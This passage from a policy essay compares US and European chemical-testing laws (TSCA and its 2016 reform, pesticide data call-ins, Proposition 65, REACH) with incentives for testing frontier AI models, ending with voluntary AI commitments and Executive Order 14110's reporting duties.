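Higher liability could also work. If the company had to pay more than 70 of the 500 in harm, it would test and disclose any danger even if no law required it to.

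The case for testing depends on how likely the danger is. With the same costs, the test would cost society more than it saved if the probability were below about 1 in 220. The chemical industry therefore had some reason to object to paying for tests on a hunch, although a regulator may need test results to tell whether the probability is 1 in 5 or 1 in 500.

### Penalty defaults

A ban on untested products is an example of what lawyers call a penalty default. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) traces the term to a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. When a contract leaves something out, the law fills the gap with a default term, usually one the parties would probably have chosen. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some default terms are deliberately unattractive, so that a party who wants something better has to reveal information by asking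 for it. For example, a carrier that delivers late generally pays only for losses it could have foreseen. A customer who would lose a large sum from a delay therefore has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand.

Karkkainen applied the idea to regulation. In his version, the government sets a harsh requirement, but a company can avoid it by getting approval for an alternative that ideally protects the environment at least as well. To get approval, the company has to investigate its own activities and share what it learns. He found this structure in several existing American laws, including the Endangered Species Act. Pesticide rules, warning rules and European chemicals rules have used versions of it to put companies at a disadvantage when data are missing.

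Under the 1976 Act, companies could generally sell a chemical unless EPA acted, which is the opposite of a penalty default. EPA's power to limit production of a new chemical until it received the data came closer to one.

A harsh default can also remove useful products from the market. In the worked example, the company would abandon the product if the test cost more than 88. Applegate noted that some people saw this as an advantage of demanding more data on pesticides, since a company might withdraw a marginally useful product rather than pay for expensive research. The advantage is smaller if the product was safe and people needed it.

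Critics of flexible regulation worry that powerful companies will negotiate weak alternatives. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, objects instead that rules meant to force disclosure produce "too much of the wrong kind of information" and often fail to change behaviour. A company facing a penalty default will produce whatever evidence gets its product approved, so the rule's usefulness depends on what evidence the regulator asks for.

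### How far the theory fits AI developers

The worked example leaves out several things that affect a real company's decision. Testing may also improve the product, customers may insist on it, and the company's reputation may suffer if it is careless. A court may punish the company more severely for hiding a danger it knew about.

AI probably differs from chemicals most in how much safety testing overlaps with product development. Developers have to measure what their models can do because that is what they sell, and some dangerous abilities are also selling points. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that a new model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including in every major operating system and web browser. The manufacturer of an industrial solvent had no similar reason to advertise the solvent's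 toxicity. Testing can also help a developer repair its safeguards, as when government testers found jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. In the worked example, the company would test even under a disclosure duty if testing added more than 9 to its earnings.

This incentive is weaker for some of the tests governments most want. A trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen can be slow and expensive, and few customers will pay more for a model because it didn't help. Business customers may well demand evidence that a model won't leak their data or make costly mistakes, since they would suffer the consequences. They have less reason to demand evidence about harm to the public, and they would struggle to check it because there are few standard tests and they have little access to the model's internals.

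Reputation can be a strong incentive to test, because a few well-known companies build the leading models and the public would quickly learn whose model had caused a disaster. By contrast, few people could have named a manufacturer of 2-ethylhexanoic acid. But fear of bad publicity can also discourage testing. In the worked example, if disclosing a danger reduced the company's earnings to zero, testing under a disclosure duty would be worth 78, compared with 95 for not testing.

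Like a disclosure duty, punishing companies for hiding a known danger makes concealment less attractive but leaves them free not to find out whether a danger exists. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, so he calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse". He still defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits against developers, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. But he also wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is harmed.

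In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability would remove the disclosure problem, but the model assumes every victim receives full compensation. AI developers may not have enough money to compensate everyone after a catastrophe, and victims may be unable to prove which AI model contributed to it. A developer that expects to pay for only a small part of the damage has the same incentive not to test as the company in the worked example.

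Developers run many safety tests, although the example, taken literally, predicts that they won't test at all. The theory is more useful for predicting that they will neglect tests that are expensive, do little for the product and concern harm to outsiders. A law that only makes developers disclose their results gives them no new reason to run those tests, and may give them another reason not to.

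## Pesticide, warning and European rules that made missing data costly

A company benefits from skipping a test only if it can keep selling without the result. Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, it usually could. Other laws gave companies more reason to test. A company without data could lose its right to sell a pesticide under US pesticide law, have to put a cancer warning on a product under California's Proposition 65, or lose access to the European chemicals market under the European Union's REACH regulation.

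### Pesticides

With a few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* section, EPA publishes guidelines on the data it requires, and the applicant has to supply or cite that data. EPA registers the pesticide only if it decides the product will work without unreasonable harm. The 1976 Act had a similar test of unreasonable risk, but EPA had to find the evidence itself.

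The duty to test continues after registration. If EPA decides it needs more data to keep a pesticide registered, it sends the manufacturers a data call-in, and they have 90 days to show that they are taking steps to produce the data. If a company fails to do so, EPA can issue a notice of intent to suspend its registration. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the company complies or someone affected requests a hearing. The hearing covers only whether the company did what EPA required and what should happen to existing stocks, not whether the pesticide is safe. EPA avoids the circular problem of having to show that a pesticide may be dangerous before it can demand a test.

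The law also limits competitors' ability to use a company's results for free. Manufacturers of the same pesticide can share the cost of answering a call-in, and an arbitrator can settle the terms if they disagree. For a new active ingredient, the company that submitted the original data generally has ten years of exclusive use. For other data, the company that submitted them has a right to payment for 15 years after submission. During that time a rival can rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay, and EPA does not delay the rival's registration while they dispute the price.

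That price can be much higher than a share of the cost of the tests. In *Stauffer Chemical Co. v. PPG Industries* (1983), arbitrators valued PPG's early entry into the market at about $14 million, while an equal share of the data's cost would have been about $1.5 million. Companies also claimed some of their pesticide data as trade secrets.

EPA was slow to use its powers in the case of Dacthal, a weedkiller for crops such as broccoli and onions. In January 2013 it told AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to submit more than 20 studies within three years. One was to measure how the chemical affected the thyroid in adults and in the young before and after birth. AMVAC sent some studies, several of them inadequate, but not the thyroid study. EPA waited until April 2022, six years after the deadline, to issue a notice of intent to suspend. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study that August. After analysing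 it, EPA estimated that some pregnant workers could be exposed to four to 20 times the level that was safe for a fetus.

AMVAC still owed other data, and EPA suspended its registration in August 2023, almost 16 months after the notice. The suspension applied only to the concentrated chemical used to make finished products (EPA 2023). Shops could still sell existing stocks of those products, and farmers could still use them. In November EPA lifted the suspension because AMVAC had sent enough data, even though the thyroid study had revealed a serious danger. A suspension for missing data ends when the data arrive, so EPA needed a different power to deal with the danger. In August 2024 it issued an emergency order that stopped all use (EPA 2024), and AMVAC then gave up its remaining US registrations. EWG's *EPA emergency order immediately suspends all uses of highly toxic weedkiller DCPA* (2024)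 points out that AMVAC had kept selling Dacthal during the nearly ten years before it handed over the study.

EPA can also register a pesticide on condition that the company supplies missing data later. This brings new products to market sooner, but GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) found that EPA had no reliable way to check whether the promised data had arrived, so some products could stay on sale for years without the data. By June 2024 EPA had an automated tracking system and had stopped using conditional registrations for new active ingredients.

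### Fraud in the laboratory

A company that needs test results to sell its product has a reason to want favorable ones. In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) did more than a third of the toxicology tests performed by private American laboratories. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) describes how its staff replaced dead rats with live ones and invented body weights. When a draft IBT report called one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals "slightly tumorigenic", a Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. Rosner and Markowitz have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, but the fraud is well established. In 1983 a federal court convicted three men who had worked at IBT, one of whom had moved to Monsanto.

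The scandal led to Good Laboratory Practice rules, which set standards for running and recording safety studies, but EPA's enforcement has been limited. Each year from 2009 to 2013, EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of an estimated 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories, according to GAO. At that rate, inspecting every laboratory once would take at least 17 years.

In 2023 an EPA reviewer became suspicious of two studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in India. Indian inspectors then audited 58 of the laboratory's studies and confirmed that most contained falsified data (EPA, 2024). Requiring AI developers to pass an evaluation before release would create the same risk of falsified results, especially if the developers chose and paid the evaluator.

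### Proposition 65

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before knowingly exposing them to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. According to Cranor's *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65*, a business can give the warning, reduce the exposure, stop selling the product, or prove that the exposure is too small to need a warning.

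The business bears the burden of persuasion. For a carcinogen, it must show that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it must show that exposure is less than a thousandth of the level at which studies found no effect. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. Private groups can sue if public prosecutors do not, and they keep a quarter of any penalty.

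California's rules gave businesses a reason to want official safety limits. Under the 1976 federal Act, a company had little to gain from helping EPA decide how much of a chemical was safe. In California, a company without an official limit had to calculate its own and defend it in court. In 1991 a state scientific committee recommended that California calculate how potent each listed carcinogen was, partly to help businesses. A company can omit the warning if its exposures stay below the resulting "safe harbor" level. *Businesses and Proposition 65*, guidance from OEHHA, the state agency that runs the list, reports more than 300 of these levels for a list of about 900 substances. After an appeals court upheld the level for lead, CalChamber's *California Court of Appeal Upholds Lead Safe Harbor Under Proposition 65* (2018) noted that companies had relied on it for more than 25 years.

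An official limit does not settle every dispute, because it applies to a person's daily exposure, not to the amount of a chemical in a product. A company that sells keys, for example, still has to work out how much of the lead in them ends up in someone's body. Steptoe's *Can Your Company Use the Safe Harbor Defense to Escape Liability*, advice from a law firm that defends businesses, says this turns a case into a dispute between experts. Many companies settle even when they know that exposure from their products is below the limit.

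Warning about everything is often the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit. According to CalChamber's *Proposition 65*, companies add warnings even when the exposure is trivial, and the California Supreme Court has acknowledged that the law can lead to "over-warning". If most products carry the same label, shoppers cannot tell which of them are dangerous. A company that adds the label also no longer needs to measure anything. Critics also object to the lawyers' share of the settlement money. Arnold & Porter's *Proposition 65 Recent Chemical Listings* (2017) cites settlements worth $26.2 million, of which nearly 70% went to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

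The best defence of Proposition 65 is that companies changed their products to avoid the warning label. Rechtschaffen and Williams (2005), in *The Continued Success of Proposition 65 in Reducing Toxic Exposures*, report that an environmental group sued 14 manufacturers of electrical tape that contained lead. The settlements required only warnings, but all but one of the manufacturers stopped adding lead. The makers of Kaopectate, a diarrhoea medicine, agreed to remove 95% of the lead from its children's products nationwide. A single child's dose had contained more than 55 times the amount that required a warning. These examples were chosen because they were successes, and Cranor cautions that finding out how much of the overall reduction in exposure came from the law would require comparing California with other states.

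Proposition 65 is less effective at discovering unknown dangers. It applies only after a scientific body or government agency has identified a chemical as harmful, and companies learned that they could avoid trouble by keeping a chemical off the list. A manufacturer of an unlisted chemical may therefore prefer not to find out whether it causes cancer. A similar law for AI would encourage developers to measure and reduce recognised dangers but give them little reason to look for new ones.

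### REACH

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) came into force in June 2007. It requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year in the European Economic Area to register the chemical with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier on its properties, hazards and uses. Liebler's *Better Safe Than Sorry* explains the principle of "no data, no market". A company that does not submit the required data loses access to a European market then worth $558 billion a year. Unlike the 1976 US Act, REACH also applied this condition to chemicals already on sale.

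Companies must provide more information about chemicals made in larger volumes. Small quantities require fairly basic data, while quantities above 100 tonnes a year also require data on matters including the effects of repeated exposure and harm to a developing fetus. Companies had to register most chemicals above 1,000 tonnes by 2010, those above 100 tonnes by 2013 and the rest by 2018. Volume is a crude measure of danger that needs no test results, like a computing threshold for AI.

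Companies that make the same chemical normally submit their hazard data together through a lead company, so they share the cost and avoid repeating animal tests. By the last deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals, whereas EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 in the first three decades of the 1976 Act. Registrations and test orders are not equivalent, because much of the European information came from older studies.

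### What was in the dossiers

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) examined the quality of the dossiers for the country's environment agency. It began by checking seven kinds of information in each of 1,932 dossiers from 2010. BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, the first report from the project, found only one dossier that met the requirements on every point. BfR could not reach a firm conclusion on another 42%, and the rest, more than half, failed on at least one point. In many cases the company had tested a material that did not match the registered chemical, or had not followed the proper test guidelines.

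BfR then looked more closely at companies' reasons for omitting or replacing tests. For the high-volume chemicals, Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports 31% compliant, 32% non-compliant and the rest undecided.

Dossiers for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes were somewhat better. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in a later part of *REACH Compliance*, screened 2,053 dossiers and chose 500 at random for further checks. They looked at eight kinds of information on health and environmental effects. On average, 45% of the entries were compliant, 24% were non-compliant and 31% were undecided. At least 46% of the dossiers were non-compliant on one or more of the eight. A "compliant" entry was not necessarily backed by good science, because for many entries the reviewers checked only whether the company had met the formal conditions for leaving out a test.

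Only 12% of the entries in the larger sample contained an accepted standard test of the registered chemical. REACH lets companies meet the requirements in other ways, so the other 88% were not necessarily empty. The most common alternative was read-across, in which a company uses test results from a similar chemical. Of the read-across cases that Oertel and colleagues assessed, 61% were compliant and 17% failed because the company had given too little justification or relied on an inadequate study. Companies also combined several weaker pieces of evidence into one argument. The reviewers accepted 28% of these arguments, rejected 24% and could not decide on the rest.

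ECHA's own checks gave worse results. The agency had to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each volume band, so most companies could sell their chemicals without ECHA examining their data in detail. *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* reports that ECHA had completed 1,130 checks by the end of 2013 and found 69% of the dossiers non-compliant. ECHA had picked some of these dossiers because it already had concerns about them, so 69% is a poor estimate for all dossiers. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. ECHA then planned to check about 30% of all registered substances by 2027.

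A large majority of companies corrected their dossiers once ECHA ordered them to, according to a statement from the agency reproduced in CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved*. This suggests that many companies could have supplied better data from the start but had little reason to while a check was unlikely.

### The voluntary alternative

The United States tried to fill the same gap by persuasion. In 1997 an environmental group looked for basic toxicity tests on a sample of 100 high-volume chemicals and found them for only 29% (Adelman, 2010, *A Cautiously Pessimistic Appraisal of Trends in Toxics Regulation*). Studies by EPA and the chemical industry's trade association confirmed that the problem was widespread. Under its voluntary High Production Volume programme, EPA asked companies in 1998 to supply the basic data and make them public.

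By 2005 companies had agreed to cover close to 90% of the chemicals in the programme, far more than EPA ever covered with test rules. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation evidently persuade many companies that could legally refuse. But the programme covered only basic data, and companies that stayed out could keep selling while EPA worked through its slow rulemaking, whereas a company that refused to register a chemical under REACH had to stop selling it in the EU.

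The comparison supports making the right to sell depend on data, because pesticide law and REACH covered products that EPA could not have covered by issuing orders one at a time. It gives much less reason to trust the data. When the regulator checks few dossiers and lets sales continue in the meantime, a company mainly needs to submit a dossier that looks complete.

### Cost and animal testing

Testing is expensive, and its results are often uncertain. Adelman cites an estimate that the world spends about two billion euros a year on toxicological testing. He thinks industry's objections are especially strong for the many chemicals produced in small amounts, where a long study may cost more than the chemical earns.

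REACH requires less information for low-volume chemicals, and EPA can waive some data requirements for pesticides with minor uses. A pesticide company that registers enough minor uses can also gain up to three more years of exclusive rights to its data. Adelman warns that REACH's volume bands and its flexibility over test methods could help companies evade the rules, and the German reviews later found weaknesses in the use of those methods.

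The objection that stricter checks could lead companies to run more animal tests is harder to answer, because a study of reproductive harm can use hundreds of animals. REACH treats new tests on vertebrates as a last resort and encourages companies to use computer models and data from similar chemicals (read-across). But companies could fix some of the failures without another experiment, for example by supplying missing reasons for comparing two chemicals.

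AI evaluations do not need laboratory animals, but developers will still have a financial reason to rely on the results for an earlier model. A regulator should be more reluctant to accept read-across for AI than for chemicals. Chemists can at least compare the structures of two molecules, but nobody can yet reliably tell from the weights of two models whether they share a dangerous ability.

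## 2016 to 2026: the reformed chemicals law and what it has delivered

In June 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act. The new law, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, is named after a New Jersey senator who introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses before he died in 2013. By then, several states had started to pass their own chemicals laws, which raised fears of a patchwork of rules. Congress kept the old distinction between new chemicals and those already on sale, but changed what EPA had to show for each and the deadlines for showing it.

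### What Congress changed

To avoid the slow rulemaking under section 4, Congress let EPA send test orders to named companies without warning them first. According to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the agency can now require tests without first finding that a chemical may be dangerous if it needs the results to evaluate the risk of a chemical already on the market, to review a new one, or for a few other purposes. Outside those purposes, EPA still has to make the old findings of possible risk or large-scale production and exposure, but it can make them in an order instead of a rule.

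EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, whereas production used to begin by default after 90 days. If EPA finds the chemical "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If EPA finds that the chemical "may present" one, it must impose restrictions. EPA can now also restrict a chemical solely because it lacks information about it. But Congress still did not require companies to submit a minimum set of tests with each notice.

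Congress deleted the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban. EPA now decides without considering cost whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk. It considers costs and the availability of substitutes only when choosing among restrictions.

Congress also set deadlines for chemicals already on sale. EPA must now keep at least 20 risk evaluations under way and finish each within three years, or three and a half with an extension. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) explains that EPA has about seven years to take a chemical from selection to regulation. To help pay for this, Congress let EPA charge companies higher fees for more of its services, but only for a limited period. Congress also tightened the rules on confidentiality claims.

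### Which burden moved

Before 2016, a company with a new chemical benefited if EPA ran out of time or evidence. Now the company has to wait for EPA's finding, and EPA restricts the chemical if the evidence is inconclusive. This resembles a penalty default, a rule that gives a party an outcome it doesn't want unless it discloses what it knows. In practice the company bears most of the burden of persuasion, although EPA still has to write the finding and defend it if somebody sues.

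For existing chemicals, the burden of persuasion stayed with EPA. A chemical remains on sale while EPA evaluates it, and afterwards unless EPA can show an unreasonable risk. But the law shifted the burden of production to companies. Once EPA has selected a chemical for evaluation, the agency can make companies run tests by showing that it needs the data.

This solves the circular problem only for the chemicals EPA selects. EPA can order some tests to help it choose, within limits. But running 20 three-year evaluations at a time amounts to about seven a year, and tens of thousands of chemicals are on the market. A company whose chemical has not been selected has little more reason to test it than it had in 1976. REACH, by contrast, applied without a regulator having to select a chemical first.

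### Test orders in practice

The first test order worked well. In March 2020 EPA ordered tests of Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint, plastics and artists' watercolours, to measure how well it dissolved and how much of its dust workers breathed in. According to JD Supra, the results, along with other data that the only American manufacturer volunteered, led EPA to change how it assessed exposure and health effects. By January 2021, when it issued its next orders, EPA had published a revised draft of its risk evaluation. A test rule under the old Act would probably still have been at the proposal stage.

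EPA has issued few test orders since 2016. Its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* covers 15 chemicals: Pigment Violet 29, nine others that EPA was evaluating, and five PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that includes DuPont's PFOA. That is about one and a half chemicals a year, compared with an average of seven or eight under the slow rulemaking that Congress wanted to replace.

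The list also names new studies for only two of the 15 chemicals, although it may lag behind what companies have submitted. For two chemicals, EPA accepted existing data in place of some of the tests. A test order can therefore lead companies to submit existing studies that EPA did not know about, as well as new ones.

PFAS were supposed to account for most of the orders. Hundreds of them are on the market, and EPA has little or no toxicity data on most. In October 2021 it published a plan to sort them into categories and begin by testing one chemical from each of 24 categories. It later projected about 14 test orders a year between 2024 and 2026, about ten of them for PFAS. By the end of 2024 it had issued five PFAS orders, two of them for chemicals outside the original 24 candidates.

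EPA issued no test orders in 2025, according to *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report*, a review by Prero, Culleen and colleagues, lawyers who practise in the field. That April, EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised to carry out a PFAS testing strategy, but the agency did not update its 2021 plan.

Even a successful test order takes time to produce full results. National Law Review's *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS* describes an October 2024 order that allowed about a year for the first round of tests. EPA would then use the results to decide which further tests to require.

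This record makes it harder to blame the shortage of tests mainly on the old rulemaking procedure. The shortage persisted partly because EPA issued most of its PFAS orders on the older grounds, which still required the old findings. EPA also calls test orders "complex and resource-intensive", and it was setting up its first risk evaluations in the same years. Congress could make tests easier to order, but EPA still needed enough staff to write the orders and leaders who wanted to issue them.

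### Vinyl Institute v. EPA

No court ruled on the new power until July 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down a test order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024). The order concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that factories use to make other chemicals. EPA had selected the chemical for evaluation in December 2019, with a deadline of June 2023.

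In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test whether long-term exposure to a chemical affected reproduction in earthworms and birds. For the bird test, a laboratory would feed the chemical continuously to northern bobwhite quail. EPA had data on short-term exposure in birds and long-term exposure in mammals, but none on long-term exposure in birds. Government monitoring had found the chemical in water, soil and sediment that birds might contact.

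The companies, represented by the Vinyl Institute, a trade group, told EPA they would run both tests. The institute also asked the court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but it objected only to the bird test.

In *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Judge Henderson, 2024), the court applied the same demanding review it had used for test rules in 1988. EPA had kept some of its evidence in internal files, which it gave the institute only after the lawsuit began. The court refused to consider those files because an agency must justify a decision on the grounds it gave at the time. Most of EPA's other losses followed from that refusal.

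EPA had to describe how it had used the information already available. Its order discussed one 1979 study in which researchers injected the chemical into eggs. It mentioned data on birds exposed to a similar chemical without identifying the study, and it did not explain why the mammal data could not answer the question. An EPA official later told the court that toxicologists do not apply mammal results to birds because the animals' bodies differ too much. The court held that this explanation belonged in the order. For the same reasons, it found that EPA had not properly assessed existing information before moving to an advanced test.

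EPA also had to justify testing on vertebrates. The order stated that no suitable alternative was available. EPA's files showed that it had considered several computer tools, and its lawyers explained why they were unsuitable. One tool had found no similar chemicals, another predicted harm to aquatic species, and a third dealt with cancer in humans. None of this appeared in the order.

Lastly, EPA had to consider the cost of the tests and whether laboratories could carry them out. It had estimated that the bird test would cost $288,283, but only in an unpublished spreadsheet. Neither the public record nor the internal files showed that it had considered whether a laboratory was available.

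EPA won on exposure, the question that matters most for the circular problem. The institute had argued that EPA needed some evidence that birds were exposed to potentially toxic amounts. Henderson replied that this "reverses the TSCA's allocation of burdens", since Congress had made manufacturers responsible for developing the data. The court held that the 1988 requirement for a "more-than-theoretical basis" did not apply to tests that EPA needed for a risk evaluation. It also accepted speed as a sufficient reason to issue an order instead of writing a rule. Judge Walker, one of the three judges, did not join the opinion on either point.

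The court cancelled the whole March 2022 order, including the earthworm test that nobody had challenged, and sent the matter back to EPA. It also refused to admit a consultant's report from the institute. Companies had 30 days to send EPA existing studies that might make a test unnecessary, and could ask for more time, but the institute had done neither.

When EPA issues a test order, it must explain publicly which data are missing and why existing studies and non-animal methods cannot supply them. It must also show that it considered the cost of the tests and the availability of laboratories. It does not have to show that the chemical is dangerous or that exposure has reached a particular level.

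This burden is much lighter than the one EPA carried under the old Act. The agency already knew why the mammal data and the computer tools were unsuitable, so a few more pages explaining this might have saved most of the order. But even a mistake in the paperwork can cause serious delay. When the court ruled, the risk evaluation was already a year past its original deadline, and EPA would have to start the order again.

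The Environmental Defense Fund (2023) had supported EPA in the case, citing the agency's lack of data under the old Act. Animal welfare groups took the industry's side because they wanted EPA to avoid tests on birds.

An AI regulator might find it harder to publish its reasons for ordering a test. If it suspected that a model could help someone make a weapon, publishing a full explanation might be dangerous.

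### Deadlines and the backlog

The reform has done more to restrict chemicals than to get them tested. Marrapese and colleagues count ten existing chemicals that EPA has regulated since 2016, five through the new evaluation process and five through a faster route for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. In 2024 EPA issued a rule to phase out several uses of chrysotile asbestos, 33 years after the court threw out its earlier ban. Its rule on trichloroethylene, a solvent, bans 52 of 54 uses.

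These rules may not all last. By the end of 2025, companies or other groups had challenged all five rules that came out of the evaluation process, and EPA was reconsidering several. The agency was also behind schedule on its risk evaluations. In June 2022, an EPA official told the Senate that many would miss their 2023 deadlines.

EPA has missed its deadlines for new chemicals even more often. GAO reported in 2023 that EPA typically finished these reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time. In the 2025 fiscal year EPA completed 135 cases, down from 165 the year before, and Prero and colleagues calculate that the backlog grew by 19. The 18 notices that EPA both received and decided that year took less than six months on average. Prero and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign, but the average excludes slower reviews that were still pending when the year ended.

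A slow review now keeps a new chemical off the market, even if the chemical would have replaced something more dangerous. At least one company went into liquidation while waiting for its review to finish. AI developers would have even more to lose from such delays, because a model could be out of date long before a review lasting several years ended.

### The dispute over amending the Act

In 2026 EPA's authority to charge fees was about to expire, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. The House released a draft bill in January, and the Senate released one in February. Both dealt largely with new chemicals, where companies and environmental groups disagree about how certain EPA must be before it finds that a chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk.

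*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (Engler, 2026), submitted for a Senate hearing on 4 March, presents the industry's case. Engler spent 17 years at EPA and now works for Bergeson & Campbell, a firm that advises chemical companies and created the coalition he represented. He told senators that EPA finds that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk unless its hazards to both health and the environment are low. He said EPA does this even when its own assessment has found no risk, because somebody might use the chemical differently in the future.

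One of Engler's clients had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient that was less toxic to aquatic life than its competitors. Using EPA's own worst-case models, his team found that pollution would exceed the agency's level of concern only if a known processing site used seven times the ingredient's entire annual production. EPA restricted the ingredient anyway because the agency could not be confident that nobody would ever exceed the limit.

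A restriction can hurt sales even if it only requires precautions the company already planned to take. Customers also have to follow it and keep records, and missing records can bring fines of nearly $50,000 a day. Engler says many customers buy an unrestricted older chemical instead. This could leave the public worse off if the older chemical is more dangerous.

His figures show how much the new law changed. Between 2016 and February 2026, 85% of EPA's 1,515 decisions on new chemicals included restrictions. Under the old Act, EPA's reviews had led to some action on about 11% of new chemicals by 2005. Companies submitted at least 600 notices in a typical year before 2016, but 156 in fiscal year 2025. The number of new chemicals that companies began making or importing fell from 364 in 2015 to 42 in 2025.

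These figures are consistent with Engler's account, but they do not separate the effect of the restrictions from the effects of delays or other business conditions. They also do not show whether the missing chemicals would have been safer than those in use now. Engler argues that EPA's problem is not a lack of resources, because its output changed little after its budget rose in 2023. His own table weakens that argument, since decisions rose from 96 in 2022 to 144 in 2024 before falling to 89 in 2025.

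His most important claim is that companies avoid the expense of testing because there is "no way to test out of a restriction" unless the results show that the chemical's hazards are low. If he is right, the new law has imposed a harsh default without giving companies enough reason to produce the evidence, since a penalty default encourages testing only if good results can lead to better terms.

EPA has a reasonable answer to the complaint about hypothetical uses. Once the agency adds a chemical to the national inventory, other companies may be able to use it in ways the original company never described. Restricting the chemical at the start is one way to prevent such uses. Witnesses at other hearings also blamed the delays on companies that submitted too little data, but Engler disputes this.

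Environmental groups have argued that EPA is too lenient. In January 2025 several of them, together with labour groups, challenged EPA's new procedures in court. They said the agency routinely withheld information the public had a right to see and published notices of new chemicals late. They also objected that some persistent chemicals could still qualify for faster reviews. In August 2026 two groups sued over EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

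The House draft would require EPA to find that an unreasonable risk is "more likely than not". In 1988, the chemical industry asked a court to apply the same standard to test rules, and lost. If Congress applied it to new chemicals, the burden of persuasion would shift back towards EPA. A company could again benefit from a lack of toxicity data, unless EPA kept its separate power to restrict a chemical because of missing information.

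The Senate draft would require EPA to ignore hypothetical uses, misuse, and uses that break other federal laws. EPA would need a "cognizable basis" for treating any other use as foreseeable. If companies generally used certain controls to limit exposure, EPA would have to presume that exposure without them was not foreseeable, though evidence could overturn the presumption. The draft would also let EPA accredit outside assessors to review risk assessments, and it would add restrictions on PFAS.

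The wording matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading as the appeals court did in 1988. Few companies are likely to bring such a case over a new chemical because, as Engler points out, they would have to pay for a long lawsuit before the product earned anything.

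Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Bergeson (2026) reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress, with elections approaching, had postponed the amendments and extended EPA's fee authority only until 11 December. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. Aidala (2026) thought in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they bring in revenue, but would probably leave the rest of the Act alone.

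## 2023 to early 2025: voluntary AI testing and the dispute over evidence before regulation

When frontier AI became a political issue in 2023, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law that required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or share the results with anyone. Both governments began by asking developers for voluntary commitments. Kolt and colleagues recount that leading developers promised the US government that they would report what their systems could and could not do, and would let outsiders look for vulnerabilities. Some also promised the UK government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

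In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. Sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI frameworks before an international summit in February 2025. These frameworks are written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Buhl and colleagues counted four companies that had published one by October 2024.

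These arrangements quickly gave government testers access, but a developer could refuse or limit it without breaking any law. The two institutes had no power to require testing, whereas EPA could at least threaten to issue a test rule, however slow, for companies that stayed out of its voluntary chemicals programme.

### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden made some reporting compulsory. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The act also lets the government demand information from companies to study what an industry can produce.

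The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or intended to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps they had taken to make the model safer.

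The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily become good at them. Nobody can tell whether a model fits that description without testing it. The order avoided this problem by applying the duty, for the time being, to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company can estimate that number before training starts, so the Commerce Department could ask questions without first having evidence of danger.

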